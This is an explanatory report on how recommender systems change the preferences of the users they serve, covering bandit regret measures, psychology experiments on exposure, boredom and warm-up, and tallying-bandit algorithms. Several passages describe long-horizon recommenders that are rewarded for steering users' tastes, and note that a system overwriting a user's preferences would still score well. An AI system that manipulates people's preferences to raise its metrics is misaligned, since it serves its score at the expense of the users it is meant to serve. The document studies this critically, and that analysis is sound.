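# Preference shaping by recommender systems: how repeated exposure changes the users an algorithm serves

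## What does it mean for a recommender to change its users?

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a person, usually by predicting how the person will respond. Such systems order the posts on Instagram and Facebook and the videos on TikTok, and suggest films, songs and products. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes them as intermediaries between people who make or sell content and those who consume it, and estimates that recommended items now make up the vast majority of what people consume on online platforms. The platforms make money from engagement, which is the measured response to an item, such as a click, a like, a purchase or time spent watching.

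A recommender estimates what a person likes, but its recommendations can also change what that person likes. Someone who watches twenty recommended cooking programmes may come to care about cooking, or may get sick of it. Either way, the recommender has changed what it was estimating. The simplest models leave this out because they treat preferences as fixed. Here, a preference is how a person ranks or values items at a given time. Researchers infer preferences from what people do or say, because nobody can observe them directly.

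### One turn of the cycle

A recommender repeatedly predicts how a person will respond to items, shows the items with the best predictions, records what the person does, and retrains on the new records.

Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* page, last updated in June 2026, describes the first two steps. The system gathers posts from the accounts a person follows, and a lightweight model cuts them to about 700. Other models then predict, for instance, how likely the person is to enjoy a post, skip it or send it to a friend. The system uses these predictions to compute a relevance score for about 500 posts and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. Facebook's feed works in much the same way and, by Meta's count, uses over 100 prediction models. TikTok combines the estimated probabilities of liking, sharing, commenting and skipping into one score per video. PPC Land, a trade outlet, found the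 same principle in the code that X announced in January 2026.

The prediction itself can be quite simple. Matrix factorisation became a dominant method in the years of the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict film ratings that opened in 2006. It gives each user and each item a list of numbers, typically 20 to 100 of them, and predicts a score by multiplying each of the user's numbers by the item's matching number and adding the results. With only two numbers, one for comedy and one for drama, the predicted scores for a user at (0.8, 0.2) are 0.8 for a pure comedy at (1, 0) and 0.2 for a pure drama at (0, 1). Designers do not usually label the numbers like this. The training procedure finds whatever values best fit past behaviour.

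A user's reaction to a recommendation goes into the next round of training. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) models this loop formally. At each time step, the system scores the items, offers each user the k highest, and adapts to the choices that follow. Users can also choose on their own from items they already know about. This makes the model more realistic, since the training data mix responses to recommendations with choices the recommender did not influence.

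Recommenders rely heavily on what economists call "revealed preference", inferring people's tastes from their choices. According to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), industry has largely dropped systems based on people's stated ratings, because ratings predict behaviour less well. Facebook's feed is a partial exception, since Meta also surveys people on whether a post was worth their time. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views disproportionately capture fast, emotional reactions, which may differ from what the same person would choose on reflection.

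### Two genres and one viewer

The standard mathematical model of learning by trial and error is the bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay out differently. An algorithm has K options and T rounds. In each round it picks one option and observes only that option's result.

In a simple example, a service shows one viewer either a comedy or a drama on each of 100 evenings. Its loss, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how badly the choice turned out, is 0 if she finishes the film and 1 if she gives up. She gives up on 30 percent of comedies and 50 percent of dramas, so the average losses are 0.3 and 0.5. The service does not know these figures. To learn them, it must show some dramas, each of which adds 0.2 more loss on average than a comedy would.

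Regret measures the cost. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook, defines it as the gap between what the algorithm collects and what it would have collected by always picking the best option. Stated in losses:

regret = (total expected loss of the algorithm) − T × (average loss of the best option)

Showing comedies every night would give an expected loss of 100 × 0.3 = 30. A service that shows dramas on 20 evenings and comedies on 80 has an expected loss of 20 × 0.5 + 80 × 0.3 = 34, so its regret is 4. One algorithm that keeps regret small alternates the two genres until the difference between their average losses is too large to be chance, then permanently drops the worse one. Its regret grows no faster than the square root of T log T, so its regret per evening shrinks towards zero as the number of evenings, T, increases.

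That guarantee assumes that each option has a fixed distribution of results and that every pick is a fresh draw from it. The comedy on evening 90 then has the same chance of pleasing the viewer as the comedy on evening 1, whatever she watched in between. The assumption is fairly harmless in the textbook's example of a news site, where each round brings a different visitor from the same population, but it is much harder to believe of one person who comes back every night. It is still the default, and *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) introduces the bandit with a new user at an online cinema while taking all results from one option to be independent and identically distributed. In some versions the results drift over time, for example as a random walk, but a random walk does not depend on what the algorithm picks.

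A made-up example shows how much can go wrong. A viewer's average loss is always 0.3 for comedies, but drama is an acquired taste, so her average loss is 0.5 for each of her first ten dramas and 0.1 for each one after that. A service that tries each genre five times will probably see drama doing worse and show only comedies from then on. Its expected loss over 100 evenings is then 5 × 0.5 + 95 × 0.3 = 31. Its regret, measured against the averages from the trial period, is 1, which looks excellent. Showing dramas every night would have given an expected loss of 10 × 0.5 + 90 × 0.1 = 14.

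An algorithm can accurately measure a viewer's taste after five dramas without learning what that taste would have been after fifty. Malik, Li and Singh (2022), in *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits*, start from this kind of problem, where recommending a type of content helps to shape the taste for it. They therefore use a stricter measure, complete policy regret, which compares the algorithm with the best possible sequence of choices and accounts for how each sequence would have changed the person.

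### Estimate, menu and taste

Saying that a recommender changed what someone watches can mean several things. Suppose a film service's log shows that one viewer watched comedies on half of her evenings in January and three-quarters in December.

When a service starts recommending more comedies to a user, perhaps only its estimate of her tastes has changed. She may have always preferred comedies. When she joined, the service had no data on her, so it offered a bit of everything. After some months of clicks, its estimate moved towards comedy, and its recommendations followed.

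Or perhaps the selection changed for reasons unrelated to her. The service lost the rights to most of its dramas and filled the first screen with comedies, so she watched those. If the dramas came back, she would return to her old mix. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) warns that the options open to a user limit behaviour and can confound any analysis of it. It is just as easy to mistake a missing click for a lack of interest, when, as De Pasquale and colleagues point out, the user may never have seen the item.

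The remaining possibility is that her preference changed, which is called a preference shift. After a year of comedies she has favourite actors and gets the running jokes, and she now picks a comedy even from the January menu, from which she used to pick each genre equally often. The recommender may not have caused the shift, because people's tastes also change through friends, age and boredom. Attributing it to the recommender would require knowing how her tastes would have developed without it.

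*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) uses notation that separates preference shifts from learning and changes of menu. At time t, the user has preferences u, a list of numbers much like the one in matrix factorisation. The system offers a menu s, and the user makes a choice x that depends on both u and s. The system learns when it updates its estimate of u, the menu changes when s changes, and the user's preferences shift only when u itself changes. The log contains s and x but not u, so Carroll and colleagues have to assume a rule that links preferences to choices and use it to infer u. Any error in the rule will distort the inferred preferences.

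On a real platform, all of this happens at once. A better estimate of users' preferences changes what the system recommends, the recommendations change users' behaviour, and that behaviour may change their tastes. *Recognising the importance of preference change* describes preference and behaviour as influencing each other, and warns that this can cause a runaway loop. When the system keeps retraining, it is hard to tell whether it has learned about its users, whether they have changed, or whether it has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* treats this difficulty as central to the problem.

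### How far ahead a system plans

A myopic system picks the item with the best predicted immediate response. A long-horizon system adds up the responses it predicts over many steps and picks the item that starts the sequence with the highest total. Suppose a comedy has a 0.6 chance of succeeding tonight but leaves tomorrow's film with only a 0.3 chance, while a drama has a 0.5 chance tonight and leaves tomorrow's film with a 0.6 chance. The myopic system shows the comedy. A system that plans for both evenings shows the drama, because its expected total is 1.1 successes, compared with 0.9 for the comedy. Engineers usually build long-horizon systems with reinforcement learning, a family of methods that train software to maximise total reward over time, often giving later rewards somewhat less weight.

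Most deployed recommenders seem to be closer to the myopic end. De Pasquale and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that reinforcement learning for recommendation remained largely experimental and was not yet widely deployed, though there have been large live trials. *RecoMind* (2025), by Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, tested such a system against a conventional one on a video streaming platform and found that users watched 15.81 percent more videos for longer than ten seconds. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports a trial on 20 percent of users of the Chinese video app Kuaishou that raised average watch time by 0.131 percent and weekly retention by 0.021 percent. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes Pinterest experiments with a similar long-term aim,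 run on 1.5 percent of home feed traffic for three to four weeks. These results measure engagement and return visits, so they don't show whether users' tastes changed.

"Long" is also relative, since RecoMind plans only until the user leaves the platform, and a change of taste that took months would extend well beyond that. The two designs are also not clearly separate in practice. For example, Instagram's otherwise ordinary ranking also predicts how likely the first post is to keep a person in the feed for the rest of the session.

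A recommender's planning horizon affects whether its objective rewards changes in the user. A myopic system might show football highlights to a casual viewer because they get clicks tonight. If he becomes a fan after a season, the system helped cause the change, but its objective gave no credit for it, so the change is a side effect. If the system instead plans over a year, and fans watch twice as much as casual viewers, a sequence of clips that turns him into a fan scores higher than one that leaves him as he was, even if the early clips do a little worse. Training will tend to find the first sequence if the data or the simulator show its advantage, even if nobody at the company intended it.

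Carroll and colleagues give two reasons to expect such opportunities: more content exists for some tastes than for others, and strong tastes may produce more engagement than lukewarm ones. It is a separate question whether a given objective creates an influence incentive, meaning that every optimal policy for it would exploit these opportunities. A short horizon doesn't make a system harmless. In their simulation, the myopic recommender also drove users' preferences towards one spot, though less strongly than the long-horizon one. They reported that, as of 2022, nobody had measured how much undesirable influence happens in practice. Whether a change is rewarded or is a side effect also doesn't determine whether it is good or bad. For example, a language course that profits from making its pupils keener is rewarded for a change that most of them would welcome.

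### Workers as options

Crowdsourcing platforms hand out small tasks, such as labelling images, to many people online. This is also a bandit problem, and *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* lists it as an application alongside recommender systems. The options are the workers. Each round the platform picks one, and the loss is 1 if the worker makes a mistake and 0 if the answer is correct. The standard model assumes that each worker's error rate is fixed.

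Workers tire with repetition, but they also warm up. *Weighted Tallying Bandits* (Malik, Igoe and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of finding the best of several darts players by asking one player at a time to throw. It cites research on professionals whose first throw in a series was significantly less accurate than the rest, and who could lose accuracy again in the few seconds it took to fetch the darts. An algorithm that switches players after every throw would therefore see only first throws, and could easily pick the wrong player.

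Mathematically, this is the same as the case of the viewer and her dramas, because picking an option changes the result it will give next time. But recommendation is harder to judge, because the viewer herself supplies the standard. The labelling worker's answers are judged against a fixed standard, since a photograph of a cat remains one however many the worker has seen. If practice cuts the worker's error rate from 0.3 to 0.1, the platform has better labels. If the viewer's average loss falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the service may have found what she likes, or she may have come to like what the service shows, and the figure is the same in both cases.

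A recommender is scored on responses that it has helped to produce. Carroll and colleagues point out that even a system that completely overwrote a user's preferences would count as performing well, as long as the user stayed engaged. A better score is therefore weak evidence of better service until someone decides whether to judge the service by the viewer's preferences in January or by the same viewer's preferences in December.

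## How do liking, boredom and skill change with repetition?

A model in which a recommender changes its users needs a rule for how a person's response differs between the first exposure and the tenth. An exposure is one instance of a person seeing an item or a kind of item, or of a worker getting a task. The evidence for such rules comes mostly from psychology experiments unrelated to recommendation, in which, for example, students rated melodies or professionals threw darts.

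### Mere exposure

In February 1967 the Associated Press reported that a student had been attending a speech class at Oregon State University for two months inside a big black bag. According to the professor, the 20 classmates were hostile at first, then curious, and finally friendly. Zajonc (1968) used the story in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* to introduce the claim that repeated exposure to something is enough to make people like it more, now known as the mere exposure effect. The thing only has to be perceptible, and no reward is needed.

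Zajonc asked 100 students which word in each of 154 pairs of opposites had the more favourable meaning, and in 82 percent of the pairs the preferred word was also the more common one in print. This correlation doesn't show that exposure causes liking, because people may write more about things they already like. His experiments are better evidence because he controlled how often people saw nonsense words and symbols. The ones they saw more often came to seem more favourable.

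Later experiments indicate how much repeated exposure increases liking. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, describe an experiment in which people repeatedly saw pictures of invented but plausible products with different proportions. Each extra exposure raised the attractiveness rating by an average of 0.2 points on a 7-point scale, but by only 0.03 points when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. In *The Contribution of Attention to the Mere Exposure Effect*, 24 participants preferred advertising images they had already seen to new ones, by about half a standard deviation.

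People don't need to remember an exposure for it to increase their liking. Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner describe a 1980 experiment in *Liking and Memory for Musical Stimuli as a Function of Exposure* in which participants saw each polygon flashed five times, for one millisecond each time. When they later compared pairs of polygons, they preferred the one they had been shown 60 percent of the time but identified it as the familiar one only 48 percent of the time, no better than guessing.

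Repeated exposure does not always increase liking. Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015), in *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, found that exposure raised ratings for neutral and mildly pleasant smells but not for unpleasant or very pleasant ones. The Psychologist reported on a team that looked for the effect with faces and did not find it. If films work like smells, which is far from certain, a recommender could do little to make people like their favourite films more, and might not get them to like films they dislike. It would have the most influence over films they feel lukewarm about.

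### When liking turns down

Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier experiments, found that repeated exposure increased liking most for complex material, brief presentations and relatively few repetitions. Szpunar and colleagues report that the gains often levelled off after about ten exposures. A 2017 meta-analysis of 268 curves from 81 articles found that liking typically rises and then falls with repetition, though this pattern appeared only for visual material and not for sounds.

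How repetition affects liking for music depends a lot on what people hear and how closely they listen. In 2004, Szpunar and colleagues played 50 students short sequences of piano tones 4, 16 or 64 times. Thirty students listened closely and counted the tones, and their average liking stayed between 3.72 and 3.85 on a 7-point scale. The other 20 heard the tones in one ear while following a story in the other, and they gave higher ratings to sequences that had played more often. With recordings of real music, the close listeners' liking rose and then fell, while the background listeners' liking only rose. These differences may explain why the meta-analysis found no downturn for sounds.

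One explanation is that repeated exposure both reduces people's wariness of new things and bores them. Liking rises as long as the drop in wariness outweighs the boredom. This could explain why the turning point varies so much, but the theory is hard to refute because some mixture of the two effects would fit almost any curve.

The point at which repetition starts to reduce liking varies. In a 1972 study that Szpunar and colleagues cite, liking for reproductions of artworks rose over the first five exposures and then fell steadily, but liking for nonsense syllables and photographs of men did not fall. In *Listen, Learn, Like!*, people preferred melodies they had heard 32 times to melodies they had never heard. *Headlines win elections* notes that the effect can reverse for some material, especially at 30 presentations or more, but its experiment used 40 presentations of fictitious news media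 and the exposure still altered how people voted.

The timing of the ratings also matters. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* notes that mere exposure experiments usually collect ratings after all the exposures, whereas studies of aesthetic fatigue collect them continually and tend to find that they fall. Scrolling through a feed is closer to the procedure in the fatigue studies, because users judge items as they go by liking or skipping them.

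### Satiation and the missing half of the curve

Satiation is a drop in enjoyment after repeated exposure that reverses after a break. It is easy to produce, and Curmei and colleagues collect several experiments that measured it on 100-point scales. Enjoyment of a song fell 15 points between ten seconds and one minute in, and happiness with a painting fell about 12 points over three 15-second viewings. Students who chose a sticker and put it on an everyday object were 4.5 points less happy with it three days later.

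People can also tire of a whole category. In *Changing the Tune*, listeners heard music expressing one emotion 1, 2, 4 or 8 times. Their liking for music with that emotion fell as the repetitions increased, but their liking for music with a contrasting emotion did not. The difference was statistically reliable only after eight presentations. This gives some support to models that count exposures by genre, although hearing sad music repeatedly in one sitting is very different from watching documentaries over a winter.

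There is less evidence that lost enjoyment returns. In *When twice is better than once*, repetition increased liking only when other items came between the repeats, but the experiment measured a gain in liking, not the recovery of lost enjoyment. In *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021) assume that enjoyment recovers at a steady proportional rate, but they don't measure that rate. They cite marketing research in which price, product design and promotion didn't fully explain why shoppers switched brands. Satiation and recovery could explain the remaining switching, but the shoppers may simply have enjoyed the change.

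Researchers could directly test how quickly people recover from boredom by repeating something until people tire of it, giving them breaks of randomly chosen lengths, and then asking them to rate it again. Without a measured recovery rate, a designer can't tell whether someone who is tired of cooking programmes needs a break of an evening or a month.

### Warming up

The best data on short-term changes in skill come from sport. In *A serial-position curve in high-performance darts*, Wunderlich, Heuer and colleagues (2019) analysed 36,168 scores from the 2017 world championship of the Professional Darts Corporation. Players throw three darts, fetch them, and wait while the opponent throws. These scores show the weak first throw described earlier. Psychologists call such a drop in performance after a pause the warm-up decrement. For the early stages of a leg (a single game), *The Hot Hand in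 Professional Darts* (2018) reports hit rates of 35.5 percent on the first throw, 40.9 percent on the second and 42.0 percent on the third.

In a laboratory experiment reported in *The perils of the first try*, Smith, Furley and colleagues (2025) asked 50 non-experts to throw darts at a target and to swing a pointed hammer at one, in 20 rounds of five attempts each. Participants left their position for about 30 seconds between rounds. With the hammer, the average miss was 14.8 millimetres on the first swing, 9.5 on the second and 8.1 on the fifth. Participants improved less at darts, from 53.9 millimetres on the first throw to 48.6 on the fourth. The dart averages probably understate the improvement, because they leave out throws that missed the target paper entirely, which happened most often on first throws.

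Participants' first swing was poor in every round, but they also improved gradually over their 100 attempts. Half a minute away from the target undid the quick adjustment, or warm-up, but not the slower learning. A model with a single memory length (the number of most recent rounds that can still affect a person's response) has trouble reproducing both patterns, because a memory short enough to capture the warm-up misses the gradual learning.

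Basketball players improve during a trip to the free-throw line, then lose most of that gain before the next trip. *Heating Up in NBA Free Throw Shooting* (2018) covers 79,771 cases in which a player went to the line at least twice in a game and took at least two shots each time. On the first trip, players made 73.0 percent of their first shots and 78.3 percent of their last. On the next trip, they made 74.2 percent of their first shots, keeping a little under a quarter of the gain. Malik and colleagues cite a free-throw study by Phatak and colleagues, in which success rose with each of three consecutive shots, and conclude that players need at least three shots to calibrate. Players normally get no more than three shots in a row, so the data can't show where the improvement stops.

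These findings may not apply to people who label images online. Smith and colleagues attribute the poor first attempt to a mismatch between the body's movements and the target's position, which arises when people step away and is corrected when they see where they hit. Labelling images doesn't involve this kind of aiming. Crowdworkers may well warm up for other reasons, but the darts and free-throw data are not evidence that they do.

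### How quickly does the past fade?

Modellers can make old exposures fade in several ways. With a hard cut-off, an exposure counts in full for a fixed number of rounds and then not at all. With an exponential, it loses the same share of its remaining weight in every round. With a power law, the share it loses gets smaller as time passes. Suppose an exponential and a power-law-like curve both halve the weight of one film viewing after ten evenings. After 100 evenings, the exponential 0.5^(t/10) leaves about a thousandth of the original weight, the curve 1/(1 + t/10) leaves an eleventh, and a cut-off at 20 evenings leaves nothing.

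Memory experiments since Hermann Ebbinghaus's in the 1880s generally find that people forget quickly at first and then more and more slowly. A power law usually fits this pattern better than a single exponential. Malik and colleagues appeal to people's better memory for recent events when they introduce recency weights, which set how much each past exposure counts. Their definition leaves the shape of the weights open within the memory length and gives older exposures no weight. This hard cut-off is mainly a mathematical convenience.

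But recall may be the wrong thing to measure. Participants in the polygon experiment preferred shapes they could not recognise, so an exposure can still affect liking after it has been forgotten. A recommender model needs a curve for how long a change in liking lasts, which experiments on remembering words or syllables do not provide.

### From effects to equations

Curmei and colleagues turn three psychological effects into rules for updating a user's preferences, which they represent as a list of numbers, as in matrix factorisation. Their rule for mere exposure is:

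new preferences = old preferences + γ × (item − old preferences)

Here γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one exposure moves the user towards the item. The viewer from the earlier example starts at 0.8 for comedy and 0.2 for drama. With γ = 0.1, showing her a pure drama at (0, 1) moves her to (0.72, 0.28). After ten such dramas she is at about (0.28, 0.72), and her predicted score for a drama has risen from 0.2 to about 0.72.

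Her predicted score for a comedy has fallen from 0.8 to 0.28. The experiments on mere exposure don't support this drop, since they show that people come to like what they see, not that they come to like everything else less. The rule also never lowers her score for dramas, however many she watches. It does include a forgetting curve, because each new exposure multiplies the influence of all earlier ones by 1 − γ, so their influence fades exponentially.

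The second effect is operant conditioning, in which people do more of what has turned out well for them. Curmei and colleagues model it by comparing a user's current rating with a weighted average of her past ratings, which represents what she expected. If an item is better than expected, her preferences move towards it, and if it is worse, they move towards its opposite. The larger the difference, the further they move. (The printed formula subtracts in the wrong order, but the surrounding explanation makes the intention clear.) The psychological evidence is less direct here, because conditioning experiments measure behaviour, and Curmei and colleagues have to assume that preferences change along with it.

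Hedonic adaptation is the tendency to return to a usual level of happiness after a change. In the equation for it, preferences drift back towards a fixed baseline, whatever the system shows:

new preferences = old preferences + γ × (baseline − old preferences)

The equation does not include exposure, which makes it an odd fit for the experiments with songs and paintings, where enjoyment fell while people were listening or looking.

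Curmei and colleagues simulated these rules with several recommenders. Under mere exposure, a system that always showed the item with the highest predicted score made the user's preferences settle permanently on one item. Under operant conditioning, the same system made preferences rise and fall in cycles. The user liked an item more and more until it stopped surprising her. After one slight disappointment, her liking fell until she lost interest, and then the cycle began again. The researchers knew of no such cycles in the psychological literature and suggested checking for them on a deployed system, which they did not do themselves.

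They also built a recommender that showed only content in the direction the user's tastes had just moved. It did worse than a standard method when preferences were fixed. When the model included the mere-exposure effect, it beat that method on both engagement and the diversity of what the user consumed. It did so by continually pushing the user through the range of possible tastes, so stronger steering raised two metrics that designers usually welcome.

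### From minutes to months

None of these experiments followed anyone's taste in films, music or news for weeks or months. The sticker study lasted three days, and the song and painting experiments lasted minutes. Only the black bag case lasted long enough, with three classes a week for two months, but it is a newspaper anecdote with no comparison class.

Studies of songs, pictures and advertisements directly support the claim that exposure can raise or lower liking, so it seems reasonable to allow for this in a model of media tastes. But the simulations don't show how long the change lasts, because Curmei and colleagues chose the rate of drift back to baseline, γ = 0.01, for illustration and did not estimate it from users. At that rate, half the gap closes in 69 steps, which is about ten weeks if a step is one film an evening and about 35 minutes if it is a 30-second clip.

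Repeated exposure optimality is the assumption least likely to hold for media tastes. It requires some single option to end up at least as good as any other when the system picks it many times in a row. Malik and colleagues motivate it with darts and free throws, where repetition helps over the few attempts recorded. A viewer's liking tends to rise and then fall with repetition, which is evidence against the assumption unless her favourite genre is still better than the alternatives after she has tired of it.

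## How does a fading memory enter the learning problem?

The experiments don't establish how a viewer's liking will change with repetition or how long the change will last. A service has to learn both from her responses, though each film it shows may alter the next response. As the example of the acquired taste for drama showed, a service can do badly and still score as nearly perfect on ordinary regret.

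### Why ordinary regret misleads

Regret is the difference between an algorithm's total loss and the total it would have had by always picking one option. If losses depend on earlier picks, calculating the second total requires a history of picks, and the standard definition uses the algorithm's actual ones. Suppose the fixed option is a drama every evening. For evening 40, the standard definition takes the viewer as she is after the 39 films she actually watched and counts the loss if the service had then shown her a drama. It does the same for every other evening and adds up the losses. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, object that this total describes an impossible situation, in which the viewer reacts to one sequence of films while the service shows her another.

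Malik and colleagues use a more extreme acquired taste in one of their proofs. In terms of films, a comedy always has a loss of 0.5. The first nine dramas in a row each have a loss of 1, and the tenth and every later one have a loss of 0. Over 100 evenings, showing only comedies gives a total loss of 50. The ordinary regret is zero, because replacing any one of those comedies with a drama would have raised that evening's loss to 1. But showing only dramas would have given a total loss of 9.

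An algorithm can even keep its regret low by making the alternatives worse. Arora and colleagues imagine an option that always causes a loss of 1 in the next round, whatever the algorithm picks then. For a viewer, this could be a programme so dispiriting that she gives up on anything she starts the following evening. If a service shows it every night, she gives up every night after the first, but the service's regret stays close to zero because she would have given up on any other programme too.

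Ordinary regret can also count against good choices. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which repeating the same option earns half a point per round. Switching after two identical picks earns a full point, but the round after that earns nothing. In the long run, no sequence beats sticking with one option. Yet sticking with one option has an ordinary regret of about half a point per round, because a switch would have earned the full point each time.

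### Policy regret and complete policy regret

The 2012 paper by Arora and colleagues proposes a different measure, policy regret:

policy regret = (algorithm's total loss) − (lowest total loss of any sequence in a comparison group)

In policy regret, the loss of each sequence in the group is what the service would have lost by following it from the start, with the viewer reacting to that sequence. For the viewer who needs ten dramas in a row, showing a drama every night has a loss of 9. A service that shows only comedies has a loss of 50, so its policy regret is 50 − 9 = 41.

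The result depends on which sequences of choices the algorithm is compared with. Much of the research includes only sequences that repeat a single option. Malik and colleagues show what this misses, using an example with two options and a memory length of 2. An option's loss is 0 if the algorithm picked it once in the last two rounds, and 1 if the algorithm picked it both times. A viewer who likes comedies and dramas equally, but never wants the same genre two nights in a row, would respond like this.

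Showing her a comedy every night costs nothing on the first evening and 1 on each evening after that, which adds up to T − 1 over T evenings. A drama every night costs exactly the same. Against fixed choices, then, the all-comedy service has a policy regret of zero. But alternating the two genres would have cost nothing at all. (Malik and colleagues state that the ordinary regret is zero here as well. By their own formula it is T − 1, because a drama on any evening after the first would have been a success.)

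Complete policy regret uses all K^T possible sequences of K options over T rounds as the comparison group. The all-comedy service then has a regret of T − 1. The best sequence is the same whatever the algorithm does, so minimising complete policy regret amounts to minimising total loss, the usual aim in reinforcement learning.

### Why memory needs a limit

No algorithm can keep policy regret low for every conceivable viewer, even when it is compared only with always recommending the same genre. Arora and colleagues prove this with an example. Suppose that starting with one of two genres puts the viewer off the service for good, while starting with the other leaves her happy with whatever follows. A service that chooses its first film by tossing a coin has an expected loss of about T/2 over T rounds, because it can't win the viewer back after a wrong first choice. Always recommending the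 harmless genre would have led to no loss.

They therefore assume that only a limited number of recent picks matter, and adapt an ordinary bandit algorithm so that it repeats each pick for a batch of rounds and learns only from the batch's average loss. Earlier picks still affect the first few rounds of a batch, but the remaining rounds show the option's loss after repetition. Longer batches dilute the effect of earlier picks but leave fewer batches to learn from. The best batch length gives a policy regret of order T^(2/3) over T rounds, or about 10,000 for a million rounds, ignoring constants. This guarantee covers only fixed choices, so it doesn't help with the viewer who wants the genres to alternate.

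Complete policy regret is harder to control, and a limited memory is not enough. Malik and colleagues give two examples:

- A fresh coin toss each evening decides which of two genres the viewer will enjoy. Some sequence of picks is right every time, but an algorithm can only guess, and it will be wrong on about half the evenings.
- The viewer's responses follow a fixed rule, but she enjoys a comedy only after one particular sequence of the previous m − 1 films. The service has to stumble on that sequence among 2^(m−1) possibilities.

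### The tallying bandit

Malik and colleagues exclude both cases by assuming that responses follow a fixed rule and that the order of past picks doesn't matter. In their tallying bandit, the loss depends only on how often the algorithm has recently picked the same option:

loss from picking option x = h_x(y)

Here y is the tally, the number of times the algorithm picked x in the last m rounds, including the current one. The function h_x is a list of m losses, one for each tally from 1 to m. The algorithm isn't given this list, and each loss it observes includes random noise. When m = 1, this is the standard bandit problem. For the viewer who wants alternation, m = 2 and the list is (0, 1) for both genres. For the viewer who needs ten dramas, m = 10 and the drama list is nine 1s followed by a 0.

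The lists can take any shape, so liking can rise with repetition, fall, or rise and then fall. This fits the mixed evidence from psychology. Earlier models of this kind, including one of crowdworkers who tire, usually assumed the direction of the effect in advance.

The only unknowns in a tallying bandit are the K × m entries in the lists. With ten genres and a memory length of 20, that is 200 numbers. Applying standard reinforcement learning with each possible history of the last m picks as a separate state would mean 10^20 states. These methods have to learn about each state more or less separately, so their regret grows with the number of states, K^m, even though most histories differ in ways that have no effect on the loss.

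Without noise, the algorithm can learn them by picking each option m times in a row, which takes it through every tally from 1 to m. It then works out the best sequence for the remaining rounds. The regret is of order mK, however long the service runs.

With noise, the algorithm needs many observations of each entry. Collecting them all before acting on any would bring the regret back to order T^(2/3). Malik and colleagues achieve lower regret by learning and eliminating at the same time. Their algorithm considers only schedules that repeat every √T rounds, such as a 100-evening programme shown 100 times over 10,000 evenings.

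Considering only sequences that repeat a single block adds little loss. If we cut the best possible sequence into √T blocks of equal length, at least one block has no more than the average loss. Repeating that block is almost as good as following the whole sequence, because each restart affects at most the first m rounds, until the previous picks have dropped out of memory. Over √T restarts, the extra loss is about m√T.

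There are still far too many schedules to test one by one, since two genres and 100 evenings give 2^100 of them. But every schedule's loss is an average of the same few list entries, weighted by how often the schedule reaches each one. So the algorithm proceeds in stages:

1. For each option and tally, it runs the surviving schedule that produces that combination most often. It discards the first half of the run, which earlier picks may have affected, and averages the losses for that combination in the second half.
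2. It uses these averages to estimate the loss of every surviving schedule, including those it has never run.
3. It drops the schedules that are clearly worse than the best one and starts again with longer runs.

With high probability, the complete policy regret of this method is at most of order mK√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. Malik and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below order √(mKT). Their proof uses a problem in which every loss is one half, except that one option has a slightly lower loss at one particular tally. Finding that option and tally is about as hard as finding the best slot machine among a number of machines proportional to mK.

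With ten genres and a memory length of 20, the two bounds differ by a factor of about 14. They describe how regret grows and are not forecasts for a real service. The upper bound also has a constant of 1,200, so in this example it exceeds T, the most that any algorithm could lose, for more than 50 billion rounds.

The algorithm has practical problems too. It has to track an enormous number of schedules, and Malik and colleagues don't claim it is fast. It also needs to know m, an assumption they call unrealistic. They sketch a version that runs one copy of the algorithm for each possible m up to some limit and drops the copies that do badly.

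### Adding recency weights

With a memory length of 20, a plain tally treats a film from last night and one from 19 nights ago as equally important, and then ignores the older one completely the next night. The weighted tallying bandit, which Malik and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives each past pick a weight according to its age:

loss from picking option x = h_x(z), where z = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + w_m y_m

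Each y is 1 if the algorithm picked x in that round and 0 if it did not. y₁ stands for the current round, so it is always 1. y₂ stands for the previous round, and so on. The recency weights, w, are above 0 and no greater than 1, and each option can have its own set. If all the weights are 1, z is the ordinary tally.

Malik and colleagues illustrate the formula with basketball players who need a few free throws to find their range. Two players, A and B, take turns in some order. The memory length is 3, player A's weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/4, and the loss is 1 − z/3. They chose these numbers for illustration and did not fit them to shooting data. The table gives player A's expected loss on the last of three throws.

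| Last three throws | Plain tally for A | Weighted tally z | Loss on A's last throw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B, B, A | 1 | 1 | 0.667 |
| A, B, A | 2 | 1 + 1/4 = 1.25 | 0.583 |
| B, A, A | 2 | 1 + 1/2 = 1.5 | 0.5 |
| A, A, A | 3 | 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.75 | 0.417 |

In the second and third rows, player A has thrown twice, so the plain tally is 2 and a tallying bandit has to predict the same loss for both. The weighted tally differs because A has just thrown in one row and has been standing aside in the other.

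### Why weights make learning intractable

In the table, each of the four possible histories has a different weighted tally. When each weight is half the one before, this holds for any memory length because the weights work like the place values of a binary number. For m = 20, an option has only 20 possible tallies without weights, but up to 2^19 = 524,288 with them. An algorithm may have to learn a separate loss for each one.

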